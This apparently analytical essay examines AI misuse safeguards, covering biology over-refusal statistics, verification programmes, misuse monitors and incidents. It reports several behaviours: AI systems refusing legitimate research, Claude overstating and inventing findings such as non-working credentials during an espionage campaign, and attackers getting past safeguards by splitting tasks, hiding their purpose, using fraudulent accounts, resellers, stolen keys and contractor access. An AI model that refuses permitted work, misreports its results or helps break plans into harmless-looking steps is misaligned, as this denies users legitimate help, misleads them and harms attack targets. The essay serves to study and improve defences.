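On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks, in which Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday questions, such as those about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It also expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

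If the new classifier catches every dangerous request that the old one caught, about 85% of the launch fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The share that came from honest users was probably higher, because many of the remaining requests come from scientists with legitimate reasons to study dangerous things. But the 85% figure comes from the company's own tests, and Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

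The revision changed little for working scientists in the affected fields. Anthropic itself gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Similar work today would fall into the categories that Fable 5 still blocks.

A blocked request can also cost money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers stop before the model has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point. The company explains that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it does not publish the rates.

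### Measurements of professional biology

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI agents respond to the kind of work biologists do. Two companies, LatchBio and American Wetware, collaborated on the project. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, most with data files for the agent to analyse.

Sixty-one "Routine" tasks are adapted from published research. One of these asks the agent to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 tasks, called "Red-Team", are fictional and contain a hidden danger. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic.

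Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran some models in two harnesses (the software that lets a model use files and tools), which made 16 model-harness combinations. Each combination attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs in all.

The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks, depending on the combination. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks in both sets. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Systems that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect).

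Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had processed the task. For example, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request more than to the biology.

The test's design explains part of the gap between the two sets. The Routine tasks contain many words that might trigger a filter, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words and hid the danger in the data, where a filter that reads only the prompt would miss it. The results show that the systems can block honest work and allow malicious work, but not that they block more honest than malicious work in ordinary use.

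Refusing a Routine task is not always a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues stress that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that each developer may set its own threshold. They consider a system that refuses these tasks stricter than the journals that published the original work. The wide range of results suggests that developers differ in how much research they are willing to obstruct.

Wintermute and colleagues hope that agents will judge requests better if they can reason about the biology before a filter blocks the request. They tested this by asking agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, without performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were asked to perform the tasks. In one set-up, however, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the Routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. The extra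 caution therefore seems to have blocked more legitimate work than threats. Wintermute and colleagues call the results preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few reached the reasoning stage.

The benchmark does not cover Fable 5, but it includes Opus 4.8, which handled Fable 5's blocked biology questions at launch. The Opus models were the strictest in the test, so a biologist whose question was passed to Opus 4.8 had a fair chance of being refused again.

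LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of the benchmark's creators, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, as saying of bioengineering with the leading models that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Outsiders cannot easily check whether such views influenced the choice of tasks, because LatchBio restricts access to the full set for security reasons and has published only two examples.

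A researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine has described having similar trouble. After the disease resurged in Nigeria, the federal government asked scientists to develop vaccines. The researcher, whose laboratory works with bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), planned to study the genetic diversity of the Lassa strains circulating in Nigeria. The results would help choose epitopes, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognises. Wybitul's example of a grey-zone request concerned almost the same question.

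ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their answers, so the researcher turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, which helped design the epitopes. The researcher is now preparing to display them on bacteriophages for testing. This is one person's testimony about one project, and it does not show whether DeepSeek's design is any good. The researcher supports biological safeguards but asks what they achieve if another model answers the same question, and worries that scientists who study diseases in poorer countries will be hindered more than others.

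### The case for erring on caution

Anthropic defends its biology safeguards first on the ground that misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Capable attackers also know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If the harm *H* in the earlier decision rule is large enough, a developer should accept a great many over-refusals to prevent one successful misuse.

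Anthropic also argues that without a crude filter, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months until a more precise classifier was ready. That would have affected everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Biologists lost little at launch compared with a delay, since they could still use the Opus models as before, but they missed an improvement that other scientists received.

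This is a good argument for blocking some legitimate virology, but a weak one for blocking questions about mitochondria. Anthropic accepted those blocks so that it could launch early, and removed most of them about two months later. The remaining restrictions on professional research are harder to remove, because interpreting a request more accurately may not reveal who sent it.

The argument for refusal is also weaker for many defensive security tasks. An analyst investigating a break-in usually needs an explanation of what the intruder did, which would help an attacker less than a new exploit would. AI developers still have some reason for caution, because an attacker could present stolen exploit code as evidence from an incident and ask how it works.

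Nobody outside the companies can say how far the current balance between blocking misuse and serving legitimate users is from the right one. Developers publish the share of traffic that their safeguards block, or how much it has fallen since the previous version, but neither figure measures how many of the blocked requests were benign. A developer could have independent experts judge a random sample of blocked requests and publish the results by field. The experts would be unsure about some borderline requests, but even a range for the benign share would be more informative than the current figures.

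Without such data, the public debate relies on people who chose to complain. Reporters look for frustrated users, and journalists testing a new model try questions until one produces a ridiculous refusal. This makes refusals seem more common than they are. But many users who meet a refusal probably rephrase the question, change models or give up without telling anyone, so their losses go unreported. The anecdotes therefore cannot show whether the problem is large or small.

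### Does verification solve the problem?

Verification can help professionals whose needs are predictable. A penetration tester knows months ahead that the work will involve exploits and can apply before starting. Hugging Face, however, needed help with an intrusion that had spread over a single weekend. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme only after the incident, when the responders had already analysed the log with GLM-5.2.

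*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, recommends that every company that defends software have at least one verified account before its next incident. It calls the vetting fast and says that some applicants report approval within a business day. Even that is slow compared with an automated attack, and applicants cannot count on it, since Anthropic's target for its lowest tier is two days.

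Applying early for access is sensible for organisations with a security team. A small company that has never needed exploit analysis may not know the access programmes exist until a model refuses to help during an attack. It could hire outside responders who are already approved, if their approval covers client work.

Hugging Face might have been refused even with an approved account. WWT notes that the programmes still block certain categories of request for everyone, including those involving command-and-control, the systems attackers use to direct computers they have broken into. Hugging Face's log contained traces of such a system, so the safeguards would have had to distinguish the responders' attempt to understand it from an attempt to build one. Verified users report inconsistent answers, and no one has published refusal rates for these users.

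Biologists can face emergencies too. The Lassa researcher was responding to a government's call during an outbreak, when a delay of weeks could matter. Since the biology programmes mostly serve institutions, and Anthropic's began in the United States, a laboratory elsewhere might have no approved way to get access when an outbreak begins, even if its scientists could prove they were legitimate.

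## How well does each approach stop people who mean harm?

The delays and refusals that legitimate users put up with would be easier to justify if the same safeguards reliably stopped attackers. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from AI companies' reports of misuse they have caught. The companies cannot describe the attackers they missed, and they rarely learn about people who gave up.

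### Judging requests one at a time

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-in attempts succeeded.

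The operators hid their purpose from Claude. It then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including finding weaknesses, writing exploits, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude's own judgement of each task failed as a safeguard because every task looked legitimate in isolation and Claude had no information about the plan that connected them. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was so sustained. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

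Better ratings of single requests, such as those in Linder and colleagues' framework, would not have helped much against GTG-1002, because the harm came from combining requests. To detect such a campaign, a developer has to examine everything an account does, and sometimes what several accounts do together, and by then the attackers have finished some of their work. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm faster detection would have prevented. Anthropic has since improved its cyber classifiers and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

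Claude's unreliability also slowed the attackers. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. This protection will presumably weaken as models improve.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor developing malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when no single request revealed the actor's aim. Claude also refused to write propaganda or profile people for two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but it helped them with many requests for surveillance software.

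Content-based refusal works best against people who reveal what they want. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that an attacker is not very sophisticated. Stopping such attackers is still useful, since there are probably many of them. Anthropic chose the misuse cases it reports because they were notable or new, so they do not show how often its safeguards fail.

Requests for help with terrorism ought to be easier to judge, because few people have a legitimate reason to make them. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works against extremists' use of technology, ran a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers asked single questions, did not press the models after a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than a web search would. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and another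 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

The models refused about 80% of requests for information about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. With the technical content unchanged, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the stated reason for the request. OpenAI designed its safe-completion training to reduce this kind of dependence.

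The averages include small models with weak safeguards, so they do not describe how a leading model would respond. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the test. Other people had removed the safety training from two open-weight models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for operational help, and these have been linked to more than 70 deaths. So extremists do use these tools, but the figures don't measure how many of the plots would have failed without them. Verifying users would add little protection here, because no job or credential makes it acceptable to help someone plan an attack. The developer has to recognise the request and refuse it for everyone.

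### The biologists Anthropic cut off

Requests in biology are harder to judge by content than requests for help with terrorism. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of research that could help develop biological weapons. It did not name the countries or institutions. It described the people as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. They were using Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and the company banned their accounts.

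| Research | What the classifier did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread or evade immunity | Blocked the requests | After the bans, the platform's operator regained access within days and sent sensitive requests to more permissive models |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models | The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, and got what the company considers mostly clerical help |
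| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block the request | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | Let most of the work through, by design | Claude helped with the research until Anthropic banned the accounts |

The classifier worked as intended in the chikungunya and bird flu cases, but blocking the requests did not end the research. The chikungunya project continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. The other cases fell largely outside what the classifier was meant to catch. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from building known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas the toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds.

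Anthropic concludes that when a request does not reveal intent, no classifier can allow all beneficial work while blocking all harmful work. It now considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities. The company runs such a programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is also admitting the limits of its own classifier.

An ordinary credential check might have admitted these people, because they were real scientists. Anthropic was worried partly about who they worked for. The chikungunya application, for example, looked like civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Checking the institution would catch this but would also turn away colleagues doing harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts,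 most of them ordinary civilian science.

Even a perfect test of a scientist's intentions could miss a weapons programme. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them what it was for.

### Getting past a gate

Anthropic's location controls are a crude form of access control, and the biologists got past them without having to prove who they were. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly, but outsiders got access to it too. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), an anonymous source says a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced its plan for the model. Bloomberg also viewed documents supporting the account.

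Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg's report that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group got in partly through that person's access. The members reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but they used it continuously and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

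David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Lindner also thought China must already have the model, but the incident isn't evidence of that.

The weak point here was a supplier, not the vetting of customers, so a gate is only as good as the controls on everyone who can reach the model, including contractors. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group also kept its access for two weeks despite Anthropic's monitoring. No attack followed, apparently more because of the group's intentions than because of the gate.

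People can get past a gate in several ways, and each calls for a different defence.

Sometimes the account holder is not who they claim to be. Within weeks of the May bans, the operator of the chikungunya platform was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Neither had to pass anything like the passport and selfie check for Defense Access. A stronger check would be a serious obstacle to an operation that needs thousands of accounts, but less of an obstacle to a spy who needs a single account.

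Access-based gating can fail when the wrong person uses a genuine account, with or without the owner's consent. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An API key is the code that lets a company's software use a model. A hardware security key does not protect against this kind of theft, because software can present an API key without anyone logging in. Accepting the API key only from listed network addresses would make it much less useful to a thief.

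An account holder can also sell access to other people. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Checking the reseller's passport would have revealed nothing about those customers. Under its verification programme, Anthropic forbids approved firms from letting clients prompt the model, but it still has to detect firms that break the rule.

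A verified person who turns hostile has a real name and real credentials. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. If the claim was true, this attacker could have supplied the kind of bug bounty profile that speeds up an application for Defense Access. Only checks on what people do after approval would have a chance of stopping such a person.

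The share of malicious applicants who pass matters most in the earlier decision rule, but none of these cases includes that figure. To calculate it, a developer would have to know how many malicious people applied and how many of them it rejected.

### Do restrictions bind only honest users?

Clem Delangue, David Sacks and others argue that attackers can avoid the restrictions altogether. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face wrote that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy". "We defended ourselves with an open model," Delangue told The Next Web. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Sacks's complaint that such restrictions only make America less competitive. Ng accepts refusals for clearly criminal requests but would put more emphasis on responsible use than on making models safe.

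One view is that limits on hosted models affect only people who follow the rules, because anyone who means harm can download a capable model and remove its safeguards. The Hugging Face incident only weakly supports this view. The company did not know at first which model had attacked it, and the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's closed models. The incident does show that a defender needed an open model.

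Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency advising organisations on cyber-defence, provides better support. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It linked the attackers' low costs to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Much of that software was originally for security testing. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Restricting the strongest hosted models does little to prevent attacks like these.

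However, the resellers' trade is also evidence against the claim. Some attackers buy access to hosted models illegally, so those models must offer something that a free download does not, perhaps greater ability or not having to run the model themselves. The attackers in Anthropic's reports also chose Claude, although open-weight models were available. Restrictions on hosted models therefore apply to at least some people who mean harm.

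#### How far behind are the open models?

The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones. An article in Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. In that evaluation, Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

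Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the company's next major model, Kimi K3, beat leading American models on several benchmarks in July and ranked first on one for coding web interfaces. But when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested K3 on a 32-step cyberattack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so an attacker might not need to remove the safeguards.

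MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The best models are also improving. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). Restricting a capability therefore loses most of its value once open models have it, but by then the developer may have something stronger to restrict.

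#### Who can run them?

The largest open models are hard to run even after they have been downloaded. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a high-end gaming graphics card holds. The cost that Cisco Talos describes for security teams must also put such models out of reach of most criminals. Removing a model's safety training can also make it perform worse.

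These obstacles stop casual attackers more than organised ones. Well-funded groups can rent servers, and somebody could offer a modified model as a service to anyone with an account. People have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of their release. As the NCSC's account suggests, many attackers can manage with a cheaper model.

Safeguards on hosted models may also affect what open models can do. Anthropic says several Chinese companies have used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. One of them, Z.ai, makes the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results.

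Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. If this is right, restrictions on hosted models can slow the spread of dangerous skills to open models, but only if most leading developers impose them. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies.

#### What is a delay worth?

Even a temporary restriction can help if defenders act before it stops working. By late April, Mozilla had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and as of September 22 there had been no comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

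The restrictions may have given defenders several useful months. But this sequence does not show that they kept attacks down, since attackers may have needed time to adopt the new tools. The autumn attacks also exploited familiar weaknesses that many organisations could have fixed without Mythos, and a delay does not protect organisations that fail to install the patches.

The same delay would probably help less in biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send users the patch within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. But the possible harm is so much greater that even a modest reduction in risk might justify the restriction. Developers can restrict or withdraw a hosted model after discovering that it can help with dangerous biology, but they cannot recall an open-weight one.

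### Deterrence, delay and detection

Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to observe, because somebody who considers applying with a false passport and decides against it leaves no record. Z.ai's retreat from Fable is a rare visible example, and the company moved to other models rather than giving up. The bird flu researcher similarly used weaker models instead. Nobody has measured whether verification deters more people than refusal does, but it probably does, because an applicant has to take the risk of submitting a name and documents, while someone who gets a refusal can try again.

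Banning the chikungunya platform's accounts kept its operator out for only days, whereas withholding a capability can delay attackers for months, until open models catch up or somebody gets past the access controls. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the first day, although most attackers presumably had no access.

The public evidence is strongest for detection, because developers can read what happens on their own servers and connect requests that look harmless separately. But detection often comes late. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the account stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the platform further but did not affect the finished platform, which runs locally on another model. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance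 software for weapons had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the developer cannot detect anything, but the target can still detect the attack. The NCSC says that today's AI-driven attacks are easy to notice, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Successful prevention rarely leaves evidence. A year with little known misuse could mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers used other tools or that few people tried. Developers could learn more by testing their own gates, for example by hiring people to apply under false pretences and publishing how many got through. This would give at least a rough estimate of how often malicious applicants pass, though hired testers may be more or less skilled than real attackers. Developers could also report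 how long banned users stayed away.

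## What happens to each approach as users and requests multiply?

Checking the content of one request takes very little computing. The probe and classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built add about 1% to the computing used for conversations, and that percentage need not rise as the service grows. But the number of errors grows with traffic. Verifying a user takes far more resources than checking a request, but the developer does it once or occasionally rather than at every request.

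### A small error rate on a large volume

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer handles a billion requests a day, and its classifier blocks 90% of the malicious ones and one in 2,000 of the honest ones.

| Share of requests that are malicious | Malicious requests blocked per day | Honest requests blocked per day | Malicious share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 900 | About 500,000 | 0.2% |
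| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | About 500,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | About 500,000 | 64% |

In the first row, more than 99% of blocked requests come from honest users because malicious requests are so rare. Catching more attackers would hardly help, since a classifier that caught every one would add only 100 correct blocks a day. To make half of the blocked requests malicious, the developer would have to cut wrongful blocks to about one in 1.1 million honest requests.

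Requests for exploits are presumably malicious more often than requests in general, so they fall nearer the bottom of the table. False alarms are also more common among these requests, as the tests on security and biology questions showed.

If traffic doubles, both kinds of block double and the percentages stay the same, so the developer has twice as many annoyed users and flags to check. Spending two minutes reviewing each blocked request in the first row would take about 2,100 people working eight hours every day, so software has to decide nearly all of these cases.

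Researchers often test monitors, the systems that watch conversations for misuse, at much higher false-positive rates than a public service could accept. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out that a developer can stop only a small fraction of benign traffic, then report how many attacks each monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of benign conversations. That limit is useful for comparing monitors, but in a public service it would allow almost one benign conversation in ten to be interrupted.

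### Wrongful blocks in long tasks

AI agents make the problem worse, because a single task can involve hundreds of steps and a classifier may check each one. For a second illustration, suppose that every step of an honest task has an independent 0.5% chance of a wrongful block. The chance of at least one block in 200 steps is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A ten-step task would have a 5% chance of being blocked, and a 1,000-step task would almost certainly be blocked. To reduce the 200-step task's chance of being blocked to 5%, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about one step in 3,900.

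Real errors are not independent, because the steps of a task share files and history. Sebastian van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a notice that appeared during a Claude Code session after the safeguards had stopped Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 4.8 had taken over. According to the notice, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Whatever triggered the first block, such as a file the classifiers had read, may still be there at the next step.

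Correlation between blocks changes who gets blocked. Suppose that 5% of tasks contain suspicious-looking material and have a 10% chance of being blocked at each step, while the other 95% are never blocked. The average chance is still 0.5% per step. Only about 5% of 200-step tasks are blocked at least once, compared with 63% if blocks were independent, but each of those is blocked about 20 times. Most users never notice the classifier, but the agent is close to useless for the rest, and trying again does not help them much.

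Falling back to a weaker model reduces the damage if that model can finish the job. But if the switch happens at step 20 of a 200-step task and nobody is watching, the weaker model may do the remaining 180 steps.

### Harm that only a sequence reveals

Attackers can also hide misuse more easily in long tasks. In one test conversation used by Pramod and colleagues, a user leads an agent through a theft in small steps. The agent drafts an email designed to trick people into revealing their passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then logs in with the stolen passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm would be far too early at message 1, before the agent had done anything harmful, and too late at message 71, after the data had gone.

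Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the plan. Of the 17 monitor set-ups they compared, those that judged the agent's actions were good at separating whole conversations of this kind from benign ones, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all 17 were poor at raising the alarm at the right time. A language model wrote most of the test conversations, and Pramod and colleagues expect real attackers to be more inventive, so the monitors would probably perform worse in practice.

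In a prompt injection, an outside attacker hides a harmful instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did little better than chance on these attacks, scoring 0.52, while those that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. Verification has a similar gap, because checking the account holder doesn't identify who wrote the email.

Attackers can also spread the steps over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. To catch more of them, a developer has to compare conversations with one another. Comparing each new request with every stored one would be very expensive, because doubling the traffic would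 roughly quadruple the number of comparisons.

Brown and colleagues avoid most of that overhead by sorting similar requests into groups and comparing each new request with a summary of each group. A language model reads the underlying conversations only when a request looks suspicious enough or enough weak signs of misuse have accumulated in a group. The added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic, and the system caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors.

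However, the advantage shrinks as benign traffic grows very large. Brown and colleagues simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, whereas the first row of the table above has a million honest requests for each malicious one. Grouping solves much of the computing problem, but attackers remain hard to find.

*Magnet* (2026) describes limiting this dilution for a single user by keeping a permanent record of which parts of a dangerous capability they have obtained. Harmless sessions add nothing to this record, whereas a compressed summary of the user's history becomes less informative as they pile up. The developer must still know which sessions belong to the same person. Stronger identity checks help with that, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that users lose some access and privacy as a result.

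Monitoring whole sessions also reduces privacy, because the developer has to store conversations and compare one customer's work with that of others. A security team's conversations may describe unpatched flaws. Verified users are monitored too. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for unfiltered models, though some filters remain.

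### Approving enough people

By early September 2026, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using OpenAI's Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion, when Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools.

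If the true number is 200,000, OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces equal 1% of it, and Glasswing's members equal 0.1%. These shares are rough because one organisation can contain many users and both counts predate Anthropic's October expansion. Anthropic's estimate is still a better basis for comparison than the whole security workforce, since many security workers never need a model to write an exploit.

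A small number of approved users can also protect many others, if someone repairs the flaws they find. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers that an undercount because it surveyed only some of the partners.

Most life scientists likewise do not work on dangerous pathogens, so counting the whole workforce would overstate the demand for restricted biology. But the share of people who need access and have it is probably even smaller than in security, because the biology programmes mostly serve institutions.

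Identity checks can scale quickly because every applicant goes through the same process. A government has already borne the expense of issuing the passport, and software can compare it with a selfie. OpenAI automated its identity verification from the start, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports, and in April it added tiers for people willing to do more to show that they were defenders. Van de Meer applied to Anthropic's older, single-level programme on the day of the interrupted session and got access the same day.

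No government document certifies an applicant's purpose, so a reviewer has to read the applicant's plan and decide whether it is plausible, whether the owner of the systems involved has agreed, and whether the applicant needs the model for it. Public registries help with established firms, which others have already assessed, but a small firm's redacted test report needs closer reading. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than their two-week target because of demand.

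Hiring would relieve some of this. If each review took a hypothetical ten hours, 200,000 applications would occupy about 1,100 reviewers for a year, about half the number needed every day to check the blocked requests in the first illustration. But some applicants would need another review because of new models, new client services or expired evidence.

The developer could also shorten the queue by asking applicants fewer questions, but this could let more malicious users through. In the earlier worked example, approving 10% of malicious users instead of 2% would cancel the benefit of helping. Approval would then be weaker evidence that a user was not malicious, and the developer would have to offer approved users less or accept more harm.

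A larger membership also means more accounts for thieves to steal. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access and will stop accepting long-lived API keys. Software can enforce rules like these at almost any scale. On Anthropic's developer platform, for example, a workspace stays inactive until its settings comply.

### How the tiers move with each model

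Approval can lose part of its value when a stronger model appears. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) offered Blue members looser safeguards on its frontier general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and recommended the tier to most defenders. By December a Blue member could still get reduced refusals on that model, but not on the newest ones:

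| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the employer's workspace has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

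The likely reason is that the models became more dangerous. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, below its Critical threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November finding that both of those models reach Critical. When the possible harm rises, the decision rule calls for a check that fewer malicious users can pass, and Red is stricter than Blue. Blue members keep the access they had, but the models it covers are now further behind the best.

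Blue approval never made much difference for offensive work. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, because Blue removed the filters around the model but not the model's own tendency to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0%. The restriction on GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably affects Blue members more in defensive work, such as malware analysis.

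Access-based gating can also require a new specialised model and a new round of reviews for each generation. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers complained about its persistent refusals, so OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, with its own approval.

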